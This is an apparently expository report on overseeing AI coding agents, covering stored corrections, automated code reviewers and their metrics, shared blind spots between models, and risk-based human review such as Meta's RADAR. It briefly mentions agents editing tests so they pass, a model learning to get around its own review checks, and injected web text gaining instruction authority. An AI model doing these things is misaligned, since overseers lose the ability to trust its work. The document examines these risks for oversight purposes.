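Lopopolo's answer is to deliver each rule when it becomes relevant. For example, an agent can experiment freely with a new page before a linter requires it to split the page into smaller components. Lopopolo's team also relies on five to ten skills that it keeps improving, instead of a large catalogue.

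### Remembering a correction and acting on it

Stored memory spares the user from repeating a correction, but the agent may retrieve the note and still not act on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied this with 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents. They collected 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, and turned 19 into new tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as cleaning up temporary files. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

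| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, written out | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, written out | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks on whether it followed them | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules made no real difference, but checking the agent's behaviour did. The comparison with Mem0 is less clear. People wrote the rules by hand, while Mem0 built its notes from the transcripts, so Mem0 may have had worse text to work with. Zhou and colleagues were also testing their own tool, which turns corrections into checks, and they tested it here on only one user's preferences.

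Dhuri describes a separate system, ContextCov, with similar results. It turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks, and compliance rose from 67.0% with the rules in the prompt to 88.3% with the checks. The team should use automatic checks for rules that a program can test and keep written instructions for matters that need judgement.

### Turning repeated comments into approved rules

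The same review complaint on five pull requests suggests that the harness lacks something, though a single complaint may be a matter of taste. Lopopolo's team set aside a day each week to turn recurring review complaints into documentation, checks and specialised reviewing agents. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) proposes adding a rule for each accepted comment that identifies a general kind of mistake, but not for one-off slips. Each rule includes its scope, reason and date, and the comment that prompted it, so someone can later judge whether it still applies.

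Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, automated much of this at the Japanese company GA technologies. Their system collected 3,579 discussions from past reviews and discarded those that were too specific or of little value. It then showed a model the code change behind each remaining comment, without the comment. If the model raised the same problem within three attempts, the system dropped the comment, because the model didn't need a rule for it. The system turned the rest into rules, which an agent used to review developers' changes before they opened a pull request.

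Most of the rules had little visible effect. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to apply. The reviewing agent cited 259 of them, 195 led to a comment that the system did not withhold, and 94 led to a recorded code change. Some may have had no effect only because the situation they covered never arose. The researchers tried to predict which rules would be useful from features such as length and whether they included an example, but keeping the half that ranked highest was not clearly better than choosing rules at random.

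The rules also went well beyond what reviewers had written. In 12 rules that the researchers traced closely, later comments relied on 56 separate clauses. Only two of those clauses appeared in the original discussions, while 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written and 16 had no source there. One reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items in a list. The resulting rule added a warning about work that grows with every item, and two months later an agent used that warning to object to a notification inside a loop.

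Such additions can be useful. On ten constructed changes with a real problem, a model found three of the problems unaided, eight when it had the original discussion and all ten when it had the extracted rule, though ten cases are too few to separate the last two results. But the additions are a model's guesses about what a reviewer meant, and a permanent rule applies them to every later change. If the shop's system drafted "allow only one refund per order" from the complaint about a double payment, the rule would pass any test based on that complaint. Before deployment, the system at GA technologies tested each rule only on cases where it should trigger a comment. A person approving the shop's rule should also ask for a case where the reviewer should stay silent, such as a customer who returns two items a week apart, which would expose the mistake.

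Approval also matters for security. If a program automatically copies text from past sessions into an instruction file, the agent could treat a line from a malicious web page as an instruction, giving it authority that model makers deliberately withhold from tool results. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's personal repository, which three agent tools edited daily, the tools can add log entries freely but need approval to change any rule, skill or check. None of these studies compared approved rules with unapproved ones, so the benefit of approval is only inferred from how generated rules go wrong.

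People also need to remove rules. Over six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures, then replayed five of them with and without their fixes, three times each. With Sonnet 5.5, the agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure no longer occurred even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent failed to update a count in the documentation whenever the check for it was missing. These results come from one person's repository, but the method would suit any team. After a model upgrade, the shop could remove the refund rule in a disposable copy, repeat the original task several times and see whether the mistake returns. Even if it doesn't, the shop should keep the test for repeated requests, because the test is quick to run and the fault gives away money.

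### Training on users' corrections

Further training is a separate and much slower way to correct an agent. Only someone who can change the model's weights can do it, and users get the correction only when a newly trained version reaches them. It suits complaints that many users share, such as an agent editing unrelated files, but not the shop's choice of where to keep reference numbers, because another customer of the same model may want the opposite.

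*The Verification Horizon* describes training of this kind, in which the Qwen team optimised its model using signals from users' written replies to the agent, their behaviour and other patterns in the interaction. Results improved on five internal coding benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. The paper argues that users are the most faithful judges because the intention is theirs, and that their judgements are fairly hard to game because they depend on whether the work is useful.

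That argument works best for faults that users can see. A developer will immediately notice a badly arranged page or an ignored request. But the original refund function looked fine on the day the agent wrote it, and the customer who received two payments complained later, to someone else. Judged by feedback from the coding session, the function would have been a success. Training on many such sessions could teach a model to write code that looks finished and reports that sound confident, which would please users without making the code more correct.

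TellOnce offers indirect evidence that following users' preferences is different from doing the task well, although it changes the agent's rules, not its weights. In a test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Luna violated preferences in 34.7% of cases with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best competing memory system, but its task scores were almost identical (77.2 and 77.0). When the simulated users instead pointed out problems in the work, two models scored 1.6 and 1.8 points higher on their first attempts at later coding tasks than they did without memory. So the effect seems to depend on what users correct. Outsiders can't tell from a gain on a private benchmark whether a model has learned users' preferences or learned to do better work, but a company that trains on user feedback could find out by testing the model on hidden faults and tracking how often people later have to repair or reverse changes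 that users accepted.

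## Automated reviewers, how they work and what they catch

An automated reviewer can point out a fault that nobody wrote a check for, whereas tests, rules and saved corrections deal with faults that somebody has already thought of. The reviewer's output is an opinion, which a person or another agent has to judge.

### One change under review

Suppose the shop builds its payment reference numbers from the order number, in one small function. When a customer returns two items from the same order, both refunds get the same number and the payment company ignores the second. An agent fixes this by adding the current time to every number. The diff is three lines long and looks sensible.

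An automated reviewer starts with those three lines. Since the numbers identify repeated requests, it checks whether any code gets a new one on each attempt. It searches the repository (all the project's files) for the function's name, finds two places that use it, and opens only the lines around each. The refund function gets a number once and reuses it, which is safe. A newer function that pays out unused gift cards gets a number again every time it retries. Until now that number was the same each time, but with the time added it would be different, and the payment company would pay twice.

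To check this suspicion, the reviewer runs the gift card function against the stand-in payment company from the shop's test for repeated requests. Two payments go out with different numbers, so the reviewer comments on the changed line, naming the gift card function and attaching the output. It would not have commented if only one payment had gone out. The shop's test still passes because it covers only the refund function.

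The code that makes this change dangerous is outside the diff. A reviewer that saw only the diff would have to either warn about something that may be harmless or ignore something that may be serious. Searching the repository and running the code can show which it is, and so can improve both recall and precision.

Early reviewers could neither explore the repository nor run code. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in June 2024, wrote critiques of model-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that such critics caught more bugs than people working unaided, and that evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring model errors. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's later reviewer. They say that CriticGPT influenced it but was built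 for simpler tasks and didn't suit practical use. Most earlier tools saw only the diff, perhaps with a little surrounding code. The new reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models, can reason at length, explore the repository and run code, and it has targets for precision and speed. With repository access and execution, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. Trębacz and colleagues report the effects of access and execution together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

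Sometimes a reviewer needs more context than one repository provides. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change from March 2026 that was meant to clear a model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful. The bug arose where three systems met, and it got past several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. When Anthropic later ran its reviewer on the same pull requests with the other relevant repositories included, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and the company knew where to look, but it suggests that a reviewer can miss a bug either because it lacks context or because its model isn't capable enough.

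A reviewer with more access can also waste more effort. GitHub replaced the search tools in its Copilot reviewer with better-maintained ones built for a general coding assistant. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that in internal benchmarks, reviews then cost more and produced fewer useful comments. The instructions that came with the tools suited an assistant getting to know a project, so the reviewer searched broadly, guessed at file names and opened large files. Everything it read stayed in its prompt, which raised the cost and sometimes distracted it. GitHub rewrote the instructions to make the reviewer start from the diff, form a specific question, search for candidate files and read only the lines it needed, much as in the gift card example. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less than in a control group, with no sign of lower quality.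 Similar instructions did not produce the same gain for the general assistant, whose tasks often have no diff to start from.

Other companies divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's Code Review, which launched in March 2026 according to SiliconANGLE (2026), has a team of agents look for bugs in parallel. It then tries to verify each finding and ranks the remaining ones by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25, and the tool leaves approval to people, unlike Meta's system for low-risk changes. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, pairs a reviewer that reads the diff with a second agent that installs the program and uses it. In Wang and Smith's *The Verification Stack*, the second agent sends web requests or clicks through pages, posts its evidence, and states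 what it could not verify. That statement is valuable because a reviewer that doesn't mention the gift card function may have checked it or may have been unable to start the program.

### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer with a suspicion still has to decide whether to bother anyone with it. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for the expected value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

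Checking a comment takes the person time, whether or not the comment is right. The table applies the rule to two comments, one about the gift card bug, before the reviewer has run any code, and one about a badly chosen variable name. All the figures are invented, and the times are in minutes.

| | Possible double payment | Badly chosen name |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the comment is correct | 0.6 | 0.9 |
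| Cost saved if it is correct | 300 | 2 |
| Cost of human checking | 10 | 3 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 15 | 15 |
| Expected value | 180 − 10 − 6 = 164 | 1.8 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.7 |

The comment about the name is more likely to be right, but the developer would lose time by reading it. With these figures, a warning about a double payment is worth making if it has even an 8% chance of being correct. But this rule treats each comment separately. If a reviewer always commented at 8%, about 23 of every 25 warnings would be false, and developers would soon stop reading them, so a false alarm does more harm when there have been many others. Running the code first helps because it moves the probability that a warning is correct close to one or zero without taking up anyone's time.

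OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss somewhat more problems in return for comments that developers would trust. A team can shift that balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems, everything it finds, or something in between. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it lets the automated graders be oversensitive, since no developer has to read their output. The graders also often have extra information about what the task requires, while a deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer intended, sometimes from a one-line description.

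### What the companies' own figures measure

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely on its own in the cloud. The author changes the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. We can't tell from the 36% figure whether the reviewer comments too often or too rarely, because nobody knows how many of the pull requests had problems.

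The second figure is better evidence, since an author who changes the code has usually decided that the comment was valid. But an author may also make a change because it's easier than arguing, and OpenAI says Codex often helps with these changes. Coding agents can be too agreeable, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI found when its agent accepted every review comment. An author who leaves the code alone may have rejected a false alarm, postponed a real problem or never read the comment. The gap between 46% and 53% could therefore mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or only that people respond differently to comments on their own code.

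Trębacz and colleagues read the two rates as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. They watch this closely because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to get around its own checks. In another, less reassuring experiment, they took problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, and measured what share the newer reviewer found with different amounts of compute. It found a large share even with little compute, but the share was consistently lower for Codex's code than for human-written code, and it fell faster as compute was reduced.

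A reviewer's recall on known bugs is a poor guide to its recall on unknown ones. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs and an earlier reviewer found 40 of them. A new reviewer that finds 36 of those 40 has a measured recall of 90%, but if it finds only 12 of the other 60, its true recall is 48%. The measured figure would be a fair estimate if the 40 known bugs were a random sample of all 100, but a similar model found them, so they are probably easier than average for the new reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that when the reviewer reports something that isn't on the list of known bugs, the test can't show whether it has made a mistake or found a new bug.

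They also report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, which would be the most useful result, but they give no figures for it. They warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that after it introduced Code Review, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This measures how often a review gives the author something to consider. Any reviewer that commented freely would raise that share, even if its comments were wrong, and the figure doesn't count defects in the 46% of pull requests that still received no substantive comments.

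Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of wrong findings is probably higher, because a wrong finding that engineers ignore isn't counted as incorrect. Roughly half of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer lead to no change, but the two figures don't show which reviewer is more accurate, because Anthropic counts explicit objections and OpenAI counts edits.

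Code Review reports findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings per change, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Small changes therefore get more than ten findings per thousand lines and large ones fewer than 7.5, even though the tool assigns more agents to large changes. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the tool may be missing more problems in them.

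In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic looks back at bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and finds that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. That is a real gain, because every one of these bugs had got past the existing checks. However, the analysis covers only bugs serious enough to cause a known incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. It also assumes that they would have acted on the right warnings.

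### Benchmarks of several tools

Every vendor that publishes a benchmark of review tools comes first in its own, according to a report cited in *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). *CodeReviewBench* instead uses public activity on GitHub, with more than 500,000 judged pull requests from 18 tools. A model extracts each suggestion a tool made and each problem the developers fixed afterwards, then matches them. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a later fix, and recall is the share of fixed problems that match a suggestion.

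Among the 15 tools with enough data between 21 March and 20 April 2026, Cubic had the highest precision, at 75.5%, and CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%. CodeRabbit therefore missed about half of the problems that developers went on to fix, and the benchmark doesn't count problems that neither the tool nor the developers noticed. The choice of tool depends on whether precision or recall matters more to the team. Ten of the 15 tools rank in the top five on at least one of the benchmark's measures.

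These precision figures exclude the more than half of pull requests that showed no human activity after the tool's review. Zhang and colleagues left them out because nobody could tell whether the developers had rejected the comments or never seen them. That is reasonable for ranking tools, but it probably partly explains why Codex scores 66.1% here and only about 50% in OpenAI's own count of comments that led to a change. In a separate check, experts who did not know how the developers had responded judged that 60.7% of 150 comments identified real issues.

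Zhang and colleagues also tested tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests in which experts had listed 136 problems. The median commercial tool had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 46.7%. The experts' list is incomplete. It omits 41 concerns that were each raised by at least three independent families of tools, and every further review of the same pull requests found more real problems. Some of the comments counted as false alarms must therefore have identified real problems, and true recall must be lower than the figures suggest. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which runs the benchmark, and one works at Greptile and another at Augment, which both sell tools that the benchmark ranks. The two tests define a good comment differently but produce similar precision rankings, so the precision ranking probably reflects something about the tools. Their rankings on a combined score of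 precision and recall don't agree at all.

The size of a change had a larger effect than its programming language or subject. The combined score was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall was lower. This happened with every tool. It supports the less reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's figures, that reviewers miss more in large changes. It also means automated review is weakest on the changes people have the least time to read.

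A smaller experiment is consistent with GitHub's experience with its instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran one simple review harness with three combinations of models, and each combination found 48 of the 136 listed problems, though not the same 48. With a different harness, which sent the model the diff and some context in a single pass, recall varied by 15.4 points between models. How much a better model helps therefore depends on the information the harness gives it.

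Other tests produce much lower scores. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own tool with general coding agents on a benchmark called AACR-Bench. With two of the models tested, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the listed problems (recall), but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one (precision). It was more selective with Claude Opus 4.8, reaching 16% precision and 13% recall. Codex commented least, with 28% precision and 5% recall. The paper's own tool, whose makers designed the comparison, reached 25% to 38% precision and 12% to 20% recall. If AACR-Bench's list has gaps like the one above, all the precision figures are too low, but such gaps are less likely to explain the low recall.

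### What developers do with the comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Projects adopted 56.5% of the specific replacement code suggested by human reviewers and 16.6% of that suggested by AI agents. For suggestions about defects alone, the rates were 53.7% and 16.7%. Adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human ones did.

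The measure counts a suggestion only if the merged code moved closer to the proposed text, so it excludes cases where the author fixed the same problem another way. Human reviewers also propose replacement code much less often, perhaps only when they are sure, and an author who needs a colleague's approval has a reason to accept their suggestions. The gap is smaller but remains under a looser measure, which counts any related change after the first round of comments. By that measure, the rate was 47.6% when people reviewed human-written code and 24.5% when agents reviewed it.

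More than 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were questions to help them understand it, such as why the author had removed something, and some comments pointed colleagues to existing examples. Bacchelli and Bird documented these purposes of review at Microsoft, and an automated reviewer that only reports problems doesn't serve them.

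*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study of Python projects, found that developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These figures don't necessarily contradict the low adoption rate, because "resolved" on GitHub means only that someone closed the conversation, which people also do to dismiss a comment. Conversely, some accepted comments stay unresolved. Among 470 unresolved comments that had drawn a reply, developers had accepted 114. In another 112 cases, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

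When a reviewer flags something intentional, it lacks a fact about the project, so better bug-finding won't solve the problem. The shop's reviewer might object that refunds over £500 wait a day before payment, when the owner wants that delay to protect against fraud. A line in the instruction file would stop the reviewer from raising the objection again. Comments that included replacement code were the most likely to be accepted, and long, complicated comments were less likely to be.

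The studies' headline figures differ so much mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code after a comment | 46% on Codex's code, 53% on human-written code |
| Zhang and colleagues, live data | A later fix matches the suggestion, in pull requests where someone responded | Up to 75.5% |
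| Zhang and colleagues, fixed test | The comment matches a problem listed by experts | Median 44.5% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | The comment matches a problem listed in the benchmark | 7% to 38% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the conversation as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code resembles the suggested code | 16.6% |

Vendors can also define precision in a way that favours their tool. Wang and Smith report that their reviewer's precision is approaching that of people, but they count every pull request on which it made no suggestions as perfect precision. People also usually reviewed after it had already made the easier suggestions. A team choosing a tool would learn more by running it on the team's own changes for a month and recording which comments led to a fix and which later bugs it missed.

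### Shared blind spots

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses it shares. Suppose a change contains 100 defects and each reviewer misses 40% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 60% of the 40 defects the first one missed, leaving 16. If both miss the same defects, the second reviewer catches none of those 40.

Real pairs fall somewhere between. If each reviewer misses a share m of the defects and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

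share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.4, this gives 16% when r = 0 and 40% when r = 1. But independent reviewers together raise false alarms on more changes. If each reviewer raises a false alarm on 10% of sound changes, two independent ones raise at least one on 19%, compared with 10% for two that make the same mistakes.

Several studies have found that models share some mistakes, as expected when they are trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on future models to check one another.

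Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), ten judges (n) with this correlation (r) are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number past 4.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the nine judges were equivalent to only a little over two independent ones. The judges in these experiments voted on answers in general. Code reviewers don't vote, and one correct report is enough to expose a bug, but a bug that every reviewer misses gets through however many reviewers there are.

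Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it did not shrink what the paper calls their shared blind spot. If those correlations applied to the two reviewers above, the share of defects both miss would fall from about 25% to 22%.

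### Models reviewing their own code

A coding agent's work often goes to a reviewer that uses the same model. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a review adds little without a separate specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. If the model didn't consider a lost reply when writing the shop's refund function, it might not consider one when reviewing the function either.

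The evidence for self-review is stronger than this argument suggests. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested several models on 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. When asked to review the code for security, the models recognised the weakness in 70 cases (78.7%). They evidently knew about these weaknesses but had not applied that knowledge while writing. However, the test included no safe code, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The request also told the models what kind of fault to look for.

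*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another company's model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
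|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own work, while Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own. Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's code, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's code worse, so the reviewer's ability relative to the writer's seems to matter more than whether the models differ. Even with Claude as reviewer, GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude working alone. The experiment's design caused part of the harm, because the reviewer's version automatically replaced the original. In an ordinary pull request, the author could reject a bad correction, and a reviewer able to run the code would probably have noticed some of the 13 solutions that review broke.

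In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors across 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Both reviews caught 37% to 46% of the errors that either caught, compared with 52.2% when Claude did both. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded one set of Claude's reviews because of doubts about where the text had come from, and had no raw output for Claude's other reviews.

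Giving a second reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models decided whether to approve risky proposals. When different models voted on the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of the risky ones. With evidence from independent sources, the figure was 22.9%. That 40-point drop is far larger than the 11.3-point effect of using different models. The scenarios weren't code reviews, but the gift card bug poses a similar problem. Two models that read only the three changed lines could easily both approve them, whereas one that also ran the gift card function would see the second payment go out.

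## Choosing which changes a person still reads

Under review by risk, how closely a person reads a change depends on how much harm a failure could do, how easily the team could undo it, and how likely the automatic checks are to reveal it. The change that would have paid out gift cards twice was only three lines long, so a team that reviewed only large diffs would have let it through. It would also have been hard to spot among hundreds of harmless edits if people had to read every change.

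### Harm, reversal and visibility

These considerations can point in different directions, as four changes at the shop illustrate:

| Change | Harm if it's wrong | How to undo it | Would the checks notice? | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on the help page | A few confused customers | Restore the old wording | Rarely | A glance |
| A redesigned checkout page, shown to 1% of customers at first | Lost sales | Switch it off | Yes, because fewer orders go through | The parts that handle money |
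| A new format for payment reference numbers | Customers paid twice | Ask them for the money back | Only if a test repeats every kind of payment | Every line, by someone who knows the payment code |
| Deletion of old customer records | Permanent loss | Restore a backup, if there is one | Only if a test examines what remains | Every line, after a trial run on a copy |

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani argues that whether people still need to read code depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani expects teams to stop reading most code soon where both are easy, and to take longer where either is hard.

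For a single change, reading is worth the time when:

chance that a fault gets past the checks × chance that the reader finds it × cost of the failure > cost of reading

Suppose a change to either the help page or the reference numbers has a 2% chance of containing a mistake, and a reader has a 50% chance of finding it. If a mistake on the help page takes 30 minutes to fix, reading the change saves 0.3 minutes on average, which doesn't justify even a one-minute look. If a mistake in the reference numbers leads to 100 hours of chasing payments, reading saves an hour on average. These figures are invented, but they show why a team can't decide how closely to review a change from the chance of a mistake alone. Reading is also worth little if the reader is unlikely to find the mistake.

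*Agentic Code Review*, also by Osmani, adds two factors: how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. It advises teams to "tier by risk, not by author". A payment change would need type checks, tests, two different automated reviewers, a person who owns that system and a security review, while a configuration change would need a linter and a glance. That is too little review for a configuration change, because misconfigurations can be serious. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) lists them among the causes of severe incidents at a large, unnamed technology company.

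Many reviewers consider whether a person or an AI wrote a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers whether, once a change had passed the automatic checks, they would accept it without requesting more explanation. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% were willing when a person had written the change and 73.6% when an AI had. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. If a team stops requiring review of such changes, people may therefore keep reviewing them anyway.

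A team can also make failures easier to undo. InfoQ (2026) describes how Rootly, an incident-management company, puts every significant new feature behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. The company merges the code with the feature off, then gradually turns it on while examining its behaviour. This would work well for the redesigned checkout page, but for the reference numbers it would only limit how many customers were paid twice.

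### Setting the level before the work starts

Osmani describes a person who looks at a finished change and decides how deeply to read it. Michaela Greiler's *SCOPE*, short for Staged Change Oversight with Proportionate Escalation, places a first decision before the agent writes any code. Ideally the whole team looks at the ticket, specification or plan and assesses risk, which is the harm that could follow if the change goes wrong, and alignment need, which is how much shared understanding or coordination the change requires. The team writes its decision in an Oversight Record and can revise it at every later stage.

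Up to three stages follow, in an order the team chooses. Models and automated checks examine the code, the developer reviews it with or without a model's help, and other team members review it independently. Reviewers may spend more time on the plan, the agent's actions or the running program than on the diff. A low-risk, well-understood change might need only the initial review and the automated review.

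Alignment need covers changes that the two costs would miss. If the shop renames "orders" to "purchases" throughout its code, the checks will catch most mistakes and the team can easily reverse the change, but everyone who works on the code should agree to it first. Deciding early also directs people's attention to the plan while it is still easy to change, but nobody yet knows which code the agent will change. "Give each refund its own reference number" sounds like a change to refunds, and only the finished code shows that it also affects gift cards, so the later revisions matter as much as the first decision. Greiler has tried SCOPE with several teams, which identified many changes that seemed to need only two or three stages. This shows that the teams found it usable, but not that they chose the right changes.

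### One change through Meta's RADAR

Once the code is written, Meta uses a mostly automated process to decide which changes a person reads. Adams and colleagues describe its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), as a series of filters. A change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer. Suppose the shop used the same system and an agent deleted a function left over from an old voucher scheme.

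1. **Authorship and source.** RADAR first separates changes written by people from those made by automated sources. This one came from a runbook, a saved prompt for one kind of task, here the removal of unused code. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few changes reverted and few rejected by people, and merged enough changes for that record to mean something. It must also be within its daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes, and not be on a list of blocked runbooks.
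2. **Exclusions.** RADAR rejects changes to open-source code, to code that needs additional reviews, and to code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on the accuracy of public companies' financial reports. The voucher function is none of these.
3. **Risk score.** A model trained to predict production incidents ranks the change against others. An ordinary automated source must fall within the safest 20%, and an approved runbook with a strong record within the safest 50%.
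4. **Model review.** An automated reviewer reads the code and sorts each part into safe categories, such as unused code or documentation, or risky ones, such as a likely bug or a security weakness. It must find no risk and rate its own confidence at 8 or more out of 10. If another part of the shop still called the voucher function, this reviewer should notice.
5. **Validation.** Automatic checks give a final verdict. Meta's coding agent has already run its own verification before submitting the change, and it retries when a build or test fails.
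6. **Delayed landing.** The approved change waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, it merges.

Some large edits come from a fixed program that makes the same mechanical replacement everywhere. People approve the program once, and its individual changes then skip the model review. Code written by people can merge before a colleague reviews it if it meets a stricter risk threshold, by default the safest 5%, and its author meets conditions such as belonging to a team with an on-call rota. If the change also meets a second, stricter set of criteria, the later review can be waived too.

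The thresholds are percentiles, so P20 means that the safest 20% of changes qualify, whatever their chance of failing. If Meta ranks each change against recent ones and all its code becomes riskier, half of the changes will still fall within P50. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. The paper describes one organisation whose setting for automated changes effectively bypasses the score and relies on the model reviewer.

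Two runbooks that make identical changes can receive different treatment if one has reverts in its 60-day record. Meta also blocks runbooks with "test" in their names, so that no agent alters the test infrastructure without a person seeing it. This precaution is sensible because agents in ImpossibleBench often edited the tests to make them pass.

The only reason Adams and colleagues give for the financial exclusion is that constraints in such areas require human judgment. Part of the reason is presumably that reverting faulty code doesn't correct a financial report a company has already published, and the company may need to show who approved the change. The exclusion depends on what the code is for, so a person still reads even a one-line change with a low risk score.

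### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes at Meta.

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble whoever reviewed them, so these ratios don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. In the paper's example of how the risk score could be used, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that tenth would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it. RADAR applies several more filters besides the score, so selection could account for much or all of the fiftyfold difference. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not a causal estimate.

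The counting method also favours RADAR, because its revert and incident rates are based on all the changes it reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it didn't land. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did land, those changes had a little over half the revert rate of other changes and about one thirty-first of their incident rate.

A footnote gives better evidence than the ratios of what a human reviewer would have done with the same changes. Experts at Meta examined every incident. The paper's wording is unclear, but they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. However, they made this judgement in hindsight, and their company built the system.

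It's also unclear how much of this concerns coding agents. Meta's agent was landing about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, while RADAR reviewed as many as 25,000 a day. Most of the changes RADAR reviewed must therefore have come from other sources, including mechanical replacements and code written by people, and the reported rates don't separate these from the agent's changes.

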